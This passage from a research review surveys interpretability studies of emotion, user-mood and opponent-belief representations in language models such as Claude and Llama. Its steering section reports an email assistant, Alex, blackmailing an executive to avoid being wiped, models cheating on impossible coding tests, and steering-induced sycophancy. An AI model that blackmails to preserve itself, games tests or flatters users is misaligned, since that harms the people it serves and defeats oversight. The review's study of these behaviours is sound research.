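Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. In one, which is very close to the canal case, the user calls Claude's last response unhelpful and a waste of time, then asks what Claude thinks. They took readings at the end of the user's message and at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two readings were almost unrelated (r = 0.11). The "loving" direction became much more active at the colon in all eight cases, whether the user was scared, bored or annoyed.

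They then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and measured the emotions there. The readings at the colon predicted them with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the readings at the end of the user's message. In terms of variance explained, that is 76% against 35%. (The 0.11 probably comes from a different selection of directions. If all three correlations described the same data, the two readings together would predict the reply's emotion perfectly, which is hard to believe.)

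So the state at the token just before the reply mostly reflects the tone Claude is about to adopt. A probe trained there to detect annoyed users could easily end up detecting conciliatory replies instead. The end of the user's message is a safer place to measure the user's mood, though the Tylenol example is a reason for caution there too.

A complaint may also affect the emotion that the model assigns to its own persona. The researchers sent Claude insults, including one calling it completely useless. Its replies were calm, and the ordinary direction for anger stayed inactive, but a direction they call *anger deflection* became active on the replies. They had computed it from dialogues in which a speaker hides anger behind another emotion, and it responds when the context implies anger that the speaker doesn't express. In a separate test, pushing the model along a similar direction for fear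 made a frightened character insist that he wasn't afraid. If the canal user's insult activates such a direction, that could cause some of the hedging. This interpretation is uncertain because deflection directions also responded to some warm praise, which the researchers can't explain.

### Emotions that the model looks up again

Activation along Claude's emotion directions follows whichever emotion matters for the text that the model is processing or about to write, and it fades when the text moves on. A person who receives terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

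The researchers looked for a lasting representation of a character's emotion. They generated dialogues in which a character feels one of 15 emotions and either shows it, hides it, chats about a neutral topic, writes a story with a different mood, or discusses someone else's feelings. They then trained a classifier to identify the character's underlying emotion from the model's activations during that character's turns. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But it failed on ordinary documents, where even the passages that activated it most had little emotional content and activated it only weakly. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

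This negative result covers one kind of linear probe, so a lasting state could still exist in a form such probes miss. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest it might be nonlinear, or implicit in the vectors that attention heads store at earlier tokens and use later.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. The researchers used 16 short texts in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence refers to both again. When a word like "her" referred back to a calm friend, activation along the direction for "calm" was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while activation along the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. The word "her" doesn't itself convey calm, so the model must have retrieved the emotion from earlier in the text. This resembles the way Llama binds story characters to facts, although the researchers didn't patch activations to trace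 how the model retrieved the emotion.

A faint trace of an emotion can still persist between the words that suggest it and the reply. In another test, a user says that things in a marriage have been very hard in one version of the prompt and very good in the other, and both versions then describe an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, a small difference between the versions in the "happy" direction persisted through the description of the party and became large at the colon before the reply.

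This fits the lookback experiments, which suggested that in the canal case a model could store the user's mood at the complaint and retrieve it only while writing the reply. A probe should therefore also cover the tokens of the reply and any later word that refers to the user. Retrieval also makes the removal test harder, because if the researcher deletes the annoyance at one late token, the model can look it up again at the complaint for the next word. The researcher would have to delete it from the complaint onward or block the attention heads that retrieve it.

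### Two speakers with independent emotions

A model that retrieves an emotion must also keep track of whose it is. To study this, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with an emotion chosen at random for each. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. For every emotion, they computed four directions, which differ in whose emotion defines the groups and whose turns supply the activations:

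| | Activations from the human's turns | Activations from the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

Because the speakers' emotions are paired at random, the assistants in dialogues with an angry human are cheerful, gloomy or bored about as often as in any other dialogues. When the researchers average over the assistant's turns in these dialogues and subtract the overall average, the assistant's assigned emotion should largely cancel out, leaving whatever depends on the human's anger.

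The two present-speaker directions for an emotion were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker directions, but the present-speaker directions were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker ones. Claude therefore seems to use one direction for "the person speaking now is angry" and another for "the other person is angry", rather than one for the user and one for the assistant. Which direction represents the user's anger then changes when the turn changes. Both sets arrange the emotions in much the same way, with similar emotions close together.

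The researchers repeated the analysis with "Person 1" and "Person 2" in place of the human and the assistant, and again with the dialogue presented as a story that the assistant tells. The directions barely changed. The researchers found no sign of a direction specific to the user's or the assistant's feelings, though they can't rule one out.

These results pass much of the ownership test because the directions depend on the role of the angry person. A state that only detected hostile language would point the same way whoever was angry. But the same "other speaker" direction would also be active when Claude writes a detective's lines opposite a furious suspect, so it doesn't identify the user by itself. A researcher also has to know who the other speaker is at that point in the text.

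### What steering changed

The study's best-known results come from steering with directions computed from stories. These story-based directions are closer to the present-speaker directions than to the other-speaker ones. On a set of emotional messages, readings from the present-speaker directions explained 66% of the variance in the story-based readings on average, but much less for "calm" and "loving".

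In one experiment on preferences, the researchers offered Claude pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" direction raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

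Across 35 directions, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the direction had predicted preferences without steering. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the emotion and not just on the model being steered. But the steering was strong, with an added vector half as long as a typical activation vector. When the researchers steered the model towards "blissful" with the same strength and asked it to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about spreading happiness and never mentioned fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from the model no longer recognising the activity.

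Smaller pushes towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and pushes away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. When one user claimed to make paintings that predict the future, Claude normally disagreed politely, but with a push of 0.1 (a tenth of the typical activation length) towards "loving", it called the paintings a gift.

In another scenario, an early version of the model plays Alex, an email assistant that is about to be wiped and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. Alex blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. A push of 0.05 along the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and the same push along "calm" reduced it to zero. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they added it. The wording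 of the model's reasoning sometimes showed no sign of the added desperation.

These results concern Alex's desperation and Claude's warmth more than anything the model believes about someone else. The sycophancy result also adds to the support for a warm manner as the rival explanation of Cheng and colleagues' assumption probes. The story-based directions do respond to other people's emotions when those people are speaking. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes the "desperate" direction becoming active first on the executive's pleading emails and later on Alex's reasoning. But pushing along this direction throughout the scenario can't show whether its activity on the emails or on the reasoning mattered.

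### Tests of the other-speaker directions

In an appendix, Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with the other-speaker directions for 12 emotions, using the single prompt "Hi, Claude." and letting the model write up to 50 tokens. They compared each result with steering along the present-speaker direction for the same emotion. They then took six emotions with clear effects and looked for the present-speaker directions closest to the other-speaker direction for each. The numbers in brackets in the table are cosine similarities.

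| Emotion | Reply when the present speaker has it | Reply when the other speaker has it | Closest present-speaker directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Repeats what sounds like a taunt | Says it understands the user is upset, and apologises | Sorry (0.36), guilty (0.34), docile (0.33) |
| Afraid | Begs for help | Tells the user they are safe | Valiant (0.27), paranoid (0.25), vigilant (0.22) |
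| Nervous | Wonders whether to speak at all | Tells the user not to worry | Impatient (0.33), grumpy (0.32), irritated (0.30) |
| Proud | Advertises AI products | Asks about an interview and says the user is doing well | Amazed (0.29), surprised (0.29), thankful (0.27) |
| Loving | Says it cares for the user | Mourns a woman who loved the speaker | Grief-stricken (0.30), heartbroken (0.26), overwhelmed (0.23) |
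| Happy | Enthuses about the user's adventures | Hopes the user is well and is thrilled to help | Astonished (0.30), disgusted (0.29), horrified (0.27) |

Anger gives the clearest result. Although the user has written only a greeting, Claude apologises for upsetting them, as it would if it thought they were angry. The closest present-speaker emotions also fit. Other rows are harder to interpret. With "nervous", the reply is reassuring but the nearest emotions are irritable ones. The other speaker's happiness resembles disgust, which is hard to explain. Some of the remaining emotions produced text with no obvious connection to them. For example, steering with "the other speaker is surprised" made Claude welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

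The researchers conclude that the other-speaker directions may encode, or at least influence, how the present speaker reacts. Across all the emotions, the more agitated the other speaker's emotion is, the calmer the nearest present-speaker emotions tend to be (r = −0.47). Pleasantness showed no such relation (r = 0.07). The researchers suggest that the model may be balancing the other speaker's agitation, but note that these relations are only geometric and could come from the generated dialogues. The instructions paired emotions at random, but the model writing the dialogues may have portrayed a pair more convincingly when the assistant's emotion was a natural response to the human's.

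The way the directions are computed could produce a reaction component even if the dialogues were perfect. Averaging cancels the assistant's assigned emotion, but not how the assistant responds to the human's anger. A cheerful assistant might apologise cheerfully to an angry person, and a bored one might apologise without interest. Because both apologise, averaging would leave the apology in the direction for "the other speaker is angry".

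Steering along that direction could then produce an apology either because the model represents the user as angry and responds accordingly, or because the steering adds the apology directly. The cosines are consistent with both explanations. A cosine of 0.36 means that the "sorry" direction accounts for only about 13% of the squared length of the other-speaker direction for anger, but that part might cause most of the effect.

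Two tests could show whether the direction carries a belief that the user is angry or a conciliatory reaction. One would be to remove everything that the present-speaker directions span and steer with the remainder. The researchers did something similar for the deflection directions, which kept about 80% of their length, but they report no such test for the other-speaker directions. The other would be to instruct the model to play a character who enjoys provoking people. The character should gloat if the direction carries the belief and apologise if it carries the reaction.

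The researchers also don't report how other-speaker directions affect sycophancy, preferences or blackmail. They give sample replies but no rates, and they don't test whether removing the direction stops Claude from apologising to a user who really is angry. These directions are promising candidates for how a belief about the user's mood might shape an answer about something else, but there is very little causal evidence so far.

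### Concepts used to predict text

Zare, writing in September 2026, objects more generally that human writing contains a rich structure of emotion concepts, and a model that learns to predict it may absorb the relations between fear, anger and joy without having any emotions of its own. Steering doesn't refute this, because changing a concept that the model uses to predict text will also change the text. Zare adds that the fear a model represents may belong to someone else, such as the user or a character in a story. To show that an emotion belongs to the model, a researcher would need to find a state that depends on the model's own operating history and circumstances in a way that human emotion concepts don't fully explain.

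*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing Claude with animals. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation. The representations in Claude change its output without that kind of reorganisation.

Sofroniew and colleagues concede much of this. They use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour modelled on that of emotional humans and driven by internal concepts, and they make no claim about experience. They also think Claude acquired these concepts mainly by learning to predict human text. When they applied the same directions to the model before its chatbot training, the readings correlated with those from the finished model at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones.

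The objection is much weaker against a claim about social belief. Saying that Claude represents the user as angry means that it uses a concept of the user's anger to predict what comes next, which is what we would expect from Andreas's account of language models.

The researchers acknowledge a more important limitation. They write that their directions may miss some of the emotions they intend or capture others, and that representing who feels an emotion towards whom might require combinations of several directions, or the vectors that attention heads store. A user's anger gives Claude a reason to doubt that its answers will be well received if the user is angry with Claude, but not if the user is angry with a landlord. None of the published tests compares these two cases.

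### Replications in open models

Other researchers have replicated parts of the study, mainly the arrangement of the emotions. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the story-based procedure on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B without chatbot training, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. As in Claude, the directions differed most along a line from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Positions on that line correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, against 0.81 in the original. A second line, from calm to agitated emotions, matched human ratings about as well as in Claude (0.67 against 0.66). But this match depended on using all 171 emotions and the later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

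In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found correlations with pleasantness of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Correlations with agitation reached 0.45 when Gemma wrote the stories but stayed below 0.21 when Apertus wrote them.

These replications provide little evidence about social beliefs, because a model can place joy far from grief without estimating anyone's mood. In Gemma 2, the correlation with pleasantness was 0.48 in the *token embeddings*, the fixed vectors that represent words before any layer processes the context. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that even a simple word model would show a similar arrangement.

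Hollowell also ran a test that comes closer to reading a user's feelings, using 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone whose dog has just died. The intended emotion did not get the highest reading in any of the 12. After Hollowell corrected for the directions' different baselines, the intended emotion was among the top 15 in all 12 cases. But Hollowell introduced the correction after the first analysis had failed, and treats the result only as a clue. The readings also came from the end of the user's message, which had been the weaker position for predicting the emotion of Claude's reply.

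On ordinary text, 90 of the 171 directions in Gemma were most active on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so this is partly a general feature of extreme readings. In 36 cases, though, the token was the digit in a placeholder like "NAME_1", which stands for a person's name in anonymised chats. Hollowell notes that these 36 emotions, which include "embarrassed", "humiliated" and "outraged", all involve how one person relates to another. The peaks may be an artefact of the placeholders, or the model may gather a person's emotion at the person's name, which would fit the way Claude retrieved the calm friend's emotion at "her". Deleting the emotion directions only at those tokens would help to show which explanation is right.

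Nobody appears to have repeated the two-speaker experiment in an open model. Doing so would be fairly easy, because Sofroniew and colleagues published the prompt that generates the dialogues. Outside researchers could also use an open model to run the missing removal test. In that test, the user would complain and then ask about the Suez Canal, and the researcher would delete the other-speaker direction for anger at every token from the complaint onwards. If the model then gave the date without hedging, but still hedged when the direction for, say, a proud user was deleted instead, its belief that the user was angry was probably part of the reason it hedged.

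## Beliefs about an opponent's strategy in games

A model's reactions are easier to interpret in games than in conversation, because the experimenter knows the opponent's strategy and the payoffs determine which move is best under any belief about it. In conversation, nobody can say exactly how much a chatbot should hedge when its user is angry, so a weak reaction might mean that the model ignores the anger or that it judges the situation well.

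Suppose a model and its opponent each choose A or B at the same time, and the model gets these points:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 6 | 1 |
| Model plays B | 3 | 4 |

If the model believes that the opponent will play A with probability $p$, it should expect $6p + (1-p) = 1 + 5p$ points from A and $3p + 4(1-p) = 4 - p$ points from B. The two are equal when $p$ is 0.5. B is better at 0.4 (3.6 points against 3.0) and A is better at 0.7 (4.5 against 3.3), so raising the model's belief from 0.4 to 0.7 should change its move from B to A. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 should leave the move at A, so the model can be fully using a belief even when changing that belief doesn't affect its move.

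Sobotka and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. The models held fairly accurate beliefs about their opponents but played much worse than those beliefs allowed. The models may barely use their beliefs, or they may use them in a form that the researchers' probes didn't capture.

### Three games with something hidden

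The simplest of the three games is a repeated matrix game like the one above, with random payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability. The model is given the payoffs and all past moves, but not this probability.

The second is a version of Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker. Three copies of a model each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. Among the players who haven't folded, the one with the highest card wins. The hidden variables are the other players' cards.

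The third is The Chameleon, a party game for four players. Everyone sees a list of 16 words, and everyone except the "chameleon" knows which one is secret. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon has to infer the secret word, and the others have to infer who the chameleon is.

In each game, the researchers tried to read the hidden variable from the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model moved. They also asked the model what the variable was, so they could compare both its internal belief and its stated belief with the truth.

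### Internal and stated beliefs

The internal belief was more accurate in four of five comparisons: the opponent's probability of playing A, an opponent's poker card, the chameleon's identity, and the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone). The exception was the secret word in Chameleon. The researchers had no trained probe for the word, so they compared the activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words. This method is weaker, which may explain the result.

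The comparison somewhat favors the probes over the stated beliefs. The probes for matrix games were trained on about 2,600 games labeled with the right answers, while the model answered without any examples. A probe can learn to correct a consistent bias, such as overestimating how often opponents play A. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probe's training rather than from information the model has but doesn't state.

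A probe could also do the inference itself, by counting past moves that the model has only stored. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw information in Llama's prompt, including the payoffs and past moves. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which is close to the share of A's in the history. The probe's accuracy on this estimate is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred anything.

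The predictor did no better than chance on the Nash equilibrium and on the opponent's *type*. In the type experiments, the prompt describes two possible opponents, and the model has to work out which one it faces. One might play A 28% of the time and the other 63%. A run of A's then points to the second type, but if the two percentages were swapped, the same run would point to the first. A linear predictor gives each past move a fixed weight, so it can't adjust for which type has which percentage. The probe on Llama's activations is linear too, yet it stayed well above chance. Llama must therefore have already combined the moves with the descriptions in the activations the probe was given.

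This inference becomes less accurate as it gets harder. When the prompt stated the two strategies outright, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" ones. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so that the model had to work out how each would play, some probes were close to chance. The accuracy of a more flexible, nonlinear probe declined in the same way, so the decline isn't just due to the information taking a form that linear probes can't read.

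### Comparing the updates with Bayes' rule

A player should also revise its belief by the right amount after each move. With the two types above, Bayes' rule implies that seeing the opponent play A multiplies the odds that it is the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, so a model that began with a 50% belief in the second type should move to 69%.

On a logarithmic scale, the correct change depends only on the latest move. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two types' probabilities of playing the observed move $a_t$, and $b_t$ is the model's belief after round $t$, the correct and actual changes are

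$$\Lambda_t = \log\frac{\pi_2(a_t)}{\pi_1(a_t)}, \qquad \hat\Delta_t = \log\frac{b_t(2)}{b_t(1)} - \log\frac{b_{t-1}(2)}{b_{t-1}(1)}.$$

Here the correct change is log 2.25, or 0.81. A model that moved only from 50% to 60% would have changed by 0.41, about half as much as it should.

The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the actual and correct changes in a model's beliefs across many games. It measures how closely the actual changes track the correct ones, but not whether they are large enough. A model that always updated by half the right amount would score a perfect 1. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line relating actual to correct changes, which would be 0.5 for that model.

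In matrix games, Llama's internal beliefs start well, with a slope near 1, but by round 10 the slope has fallen well below 1, so the model increasingly underreacts. The coefficient for internal beliefs has also fallen to less than half its starting value by then. In poker and The Chameleon, the coefficient halves by the third turn. The rules of those two games don't fix how likely each action is, so the researchers used the model's own estimates of how a player with each card or role would act. The coefficient in those games therefore measures whether the model is consistent with itself.

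The drift in matrix games may occur because the model tracks the share of A's instead of accumulating evidence. If one of two past moves was an A, another A raises the share from 50% to 67%, but if seven of fourteen were, it raises the share only to 53%. Bayes' rule gives the new move the same weight in both cases. A probe that reads the share would show smaller and smaller updates as moves accumulate, and noise would then lower the correlation too.

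### How much the belief moves the play

To test whether these beliefs affect the models' moves, Sobotka and colleagues steered each model along its probe's direction, for example towards the belief that its opponent often plays A. They then compared the model's action probabilities with its probabilities when the opponent actually played that way. In matrix games, steering moved play closer to this counterfactual in about 70% of trials (chance is 50%). Steering did no better than chance in The Chameleon, where the steering vector came from the same crude comparison that had decoded the secret word poorly. It also did no better than chance for gpt-oss in poker.

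The 70% probably doesn't come from steering towards "the opponent plays A" simply making the model more likely to write "A" itself. Because the payoffs are random, A is the best reply to A only about half the time, so this effect would help about as often as it hurt. It would succeed more often if the models normally copied their opponents, but across games, the decoded probability that the opponent plays A had a correlation of less than 0.15 with Llama's and Qwen's own probability of playing A. For gpt-oss the correlation was higher, though still below 0.4, so copying is harder to rule out for that model.

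The 70% would be better compared with the effect of a random push than with 50%. If a model plays A 90% of the time and the counterfactual is 20%, any disturbance that makes it less certain moves its play closer to 20%. The 70% is also only how often play moved in the right direction, not how far.

In the study's other main test, which requires no steering, the researchers calculated the best move under the decoded belief and compared that move's expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The calculated move would have earned more in about 95% of matrix games.

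That figure sounds worse than it is because the researchers scored the model on its full set of action probabilities. Even a model that chose the better move 99% of the time would lose slightly to a calculator that always chose it. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play, about what a player would achieve by choosing the better move 67% of the time. Acting on the decoded belief would have recovered 96.2% of what Llama lost. The conclusion also held when the researchers counted only each model's most likely move.

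Part of the loss comes from Llama favouring the letter A, regardless of the opponent. Llama often gave the best move a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but when it was called B the probability was much lower and varied widely. Listing B first made no difference, so the preference is for the letter rather than for the first option listed.

The researchers then wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' play a great deal and reduced the bias towards A, but it didn't reliably raise payoffs. A belief in the text therefore affects these models more than the same belief in their activations.

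Stronger models do better at the last step, choosing a move that fits their stated beliefs. In games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, played nearly as its stated beliefs implied it should, and calculating the best move would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of trials. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1%. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, also drifted from Bayes' rule, but more slowly. Researchers outside the companies can't read these models' activations, so they can't tell whether the models' internal beliefs affect their moves more than Llama's do.

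### Weak use or the wrong direction

The weak steering could mean that the model has an accurate belief but makes little use of it. Or the model's choice could depend on a different representation of the opponent, which the probe's direction only partly overlaps. Sobotka and colleagues argue that these two explanations are much the same, because in both cases accurate information is available to the model and the model fails to use it.

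This is reasonable if the aim is to explain bad play, but the difference matters more for whether social beliefs shape what models write. If the probe has the wrong direction, the model's real estimate of its opponent might fully control its move, and the steering result would understate the link between the two. If the model mostly ignores its estimate, the link really is weak.

Some details of the experiment favour the wrong-direction explanation. The researchers steered at the layer where each probe was most accurate, which for the opponent's strategy in Llama and Qwen was layer 10, the earliest they tried. Llama has 80 layers, and later attention heads can retrieve the past moves again and undo the edit. In the type experiments, Llama's information about the opponent became much easier to read around layer 30, shortly before its upcoming move did (layers 35 to 40). Also, a direction that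 works well for reading information isn't always good for steering. The user-model dashboard, for example, needed a second set of probes for control.

The models may also play well without any belief about the opponent's type. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, the probes performed worst, yet Llama chose the best move 94% of the time and Qwen 86%, more often than when the prompt stated the strategies. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may respond directly to the past moves and the payoffs, without classifying the opponent by type as the researchers did.

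The prompt experiment is the best evidence for a failure after the belief has formed. Adding a sentence to the prompt doesn't require finding the right direction, yet the models still didn't reliably earn more. The letter bias would interfere with any belief, however the model stored it. Both explanations are probably partly right.

Activation patching could help separate them. A researcher would take two games with the same payoffs but different opponents and copy the model's whole state at the last token from one game to the other, one layer at a time. If this changed the move at a layer where steering along the probe's direction had little effect, the probe's direction would leave out most of what affects the move at that layer. Patching a late layer would prove little, because the copied state would include the chosen move as well as the belief.

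### The gap in other tasks

The same kind of gap appears in a task with no opponent. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss 20B move through a small grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The beliefs concern the model's own position, the key and the door, so the study isn't about attitudes or other minds. It does give the gap a useful definition. If $b$ is the decoded belief, $V(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $a^*$ is the action the model took, the gap is

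$$R = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[V(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[V(s,a^*)].$$

In the matrix game at the start, a model that played B while believing the opponent would play A with probability 0.7 would have a gap of 4.5 − 3.3 = 1.2 points.

Written reasoning reduced the average gap in the grid from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the decoded belief about position became less precise. But the grid has no stated payoffs, so the researchers had to infer the values from the model's choices. Before reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of its moves on new states, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The gap before reasoning may therefore partly reflect poor estimates of the model's values. Sobotka and colleagues avoid this problem in matrix games, where the prompt states the payoffs.

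Editing activations had little effect in the grid, while adding text had far more. Steering along a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the whole state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how sure it had been. These edits targeted the move rather than a belief about the grid, so they don't show that the model ignores such beliefs. They suggest that when a model reasons in writing, much of the effect of its beliefs on its actions may come through the words it has written.

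*Belief dominance*, a measure from February 2026, shows a closer link between internal states and answers. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models a question such as "What is the capital of France?" and the false claim that the answer is New York. As each model reasoned, they copied its activations into a separate prompt and had the model describe them. A belief's dominance is the share of layers and tokens for which the description mentions that belief.

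Crediting the false claim to Encyclopedia Britannica instead of an anonymous Reddit post made the claim more dominant. In Gemma 3 27B, the dominance of the true answer minus the dominance of the false one fell from −0.22 to −0.40. Injecting activations that encoded the answer the model had not chosen shifted its preference in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases across Gemma and Llama, compared with 50% by chance.

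These rates resemble the 70% in matrix games, and they too count only the direction of a change, not its size. But here the belief and the answer are the same word, so a push towards "New York" affects the answer much more directly. A belief about an opponent has to be combined with the payoffs before it favours any move. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues studied beliefs about facts and about what pronouns refer to. The model's view of a source's reliability is closer to a social belief, but they varied it only through the prompt and didn't look for it in the activations.

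### Opponents who cooperate

An opponent's willingness to cooperate is closer to an attitude than a poker card is. Researchers usually test it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that language models adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy partway through a repeated game. But no published study seems to have found an internal state that represents an opponent's cooperativeness and shown that changing it changes the model's play.

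The study closest to this topic is *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026). The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek play 250 games against five kinds of opponent. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they interrupted it with multiple-choice questions about which kind of opponent it faced and what it would do, and recorded the probability of each answer.

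Changes in the belief tended to come before changes in the planned move. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the belief settled 40% of the way through the reasoning, whereas the planned move typically settled only at 98%. This order would appear if the belief drives the move, but also if the model simply tends to write about the opponent first and the decision last. The researchers removed sentences from the reasoning to see which later ones depended on them, but they didn't edit the activations. The belief is also the model's answer to a question, and the model may not form it unless asked.

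The games against *tit-for-tat*, an opponent who copies the model's previous move, show how a wrong belief can sustain itself. Cooperation is the best reply in the long run. But if the model defects, tit-for-tat defects back, and after enough rounds the history looks like a game against someone who always defects. The model's average confidence that it faced tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Reasoning lowered its probability of choosing the best move from 0.71 to 0.35. A chatbot that believes a user is hostile and answers coldly might make the user hostile in the same way.

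The model can play well even when it is wrong about its opponent's strategy. Against an opponent who moved at random, it named the correct type only 26% of the time but gave the best move, defecting, a probability of 0.87, because it tends to defect when unsure.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, studied the internal activations of Llama-3-8B during the same game. A probe distinguished a history of cooperation from one of defection with perfect accuracy at every layer. They note that this was easy because the opponent made the same move throughout each history. Disabling the five attention heads that attend most to the opponent's past moves changed the probability of cooperating by only 0.04, compared with 0.22 when they disabled every head in a single layer. This small change doesn't show that the opponent's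 past moves have no effect on the model's choices, because other heads may carry the same information.

By contrast, one direction at layer 22 controlled the choice almost completely. Setting the model's position along it moved the probability of cooperating from 0 to 0.925. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos interpret the direction as the model's own tendency to cooperate. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. The same intervention made the model more likely to choose the hare, which neither a tendency to cooperate nor a belief that the partner will cooperate would explain.

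Three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but only 36% to 52% of the time when the moves were called "Circle" and "Square". So the word "cooperate" can produce behaviour that looks like trust in a partner. The larger models still took account of their opponents, since they almost always defected against the 8-billion-parameter model, which usually defects.

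Generosity can also make a model appear to trust its partner. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models (2026)* takes a steering vector from the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money with another. In the trust game, adding this vector raised the average amount sent from 16.4% of the model's money to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the amount to 2.8%. The vector probably doesn't represent a prediction of what a partner will do, because the receiver in a dictator game has no choice to make.

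Amounts sent and expected returns can even move in opposite directions. Kumar and colleagues trained one copy of the open model OLMo on flattering accounts of users and another on unflattering ones. The first copy sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 on average and the second sent $1.10, but the second expected slightly more back if it sent the full $10 ($13.20, against $12.60 for the first).

Comparing two games could separate a belief about the opponent from the model's own kindness. In the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who wants points should defect whatever the opponent does, but believing that the opponent will cooperate raises the gain from defecting from 1 point to 2. The researcher would give the moves neutral names and copy the model's internal state from a game with a cooperative opponent into one with an uncooperative opponent. If that state represents a cooperative opponent,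 it should push a points-seeking model towards defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and towards choosing the stag in a stag hunt, whereas kindness should favour cooperation in both games. The experiment would need a model that plays for points when nobody intervenes. The DeepSeek model may be suitable, since it learned to defect against opponents who always cooperated.

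## Beliefs about who is reading: a human, a machine or a grader

Before a model can estimate what the other party feels or wants, it may need to estimate whether that party is a person, another program, or a script that marks answers against a key. The kind of partner can matter a great deal. For example, Kumar and colleagues' suspicious copy of Qwen trusted a random device far more than a person. A chatbot might also answer the Suez Canal question differently if it believes the question is part of an exam.

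Researchers have found directions in models' internal representations that separate human from AI partners, human from automated graders, and tests from ordinary use. Shifting a model's representations along these directions changes what it writes. But the prompts used to find each direction usually differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell what the model believes about its reader.

### Talking to a human or an AI

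In *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, a set of slides from Princeton University, Metzgar had copies of Llama-2-13B-Chat talk to each other. Metzgar told one copy that it was speaking to "a human" (Gregory or Rebecca) or "an AI" (ChatGPT or GPT-4), but its partner was always another copy of Llama. Fifty simulated participants each discussed 40 topics, for a total of 2,000 conversations. In a second set of 2,000, the words "a human" and "an AI" appeared only as meaningless code words for the sessions.

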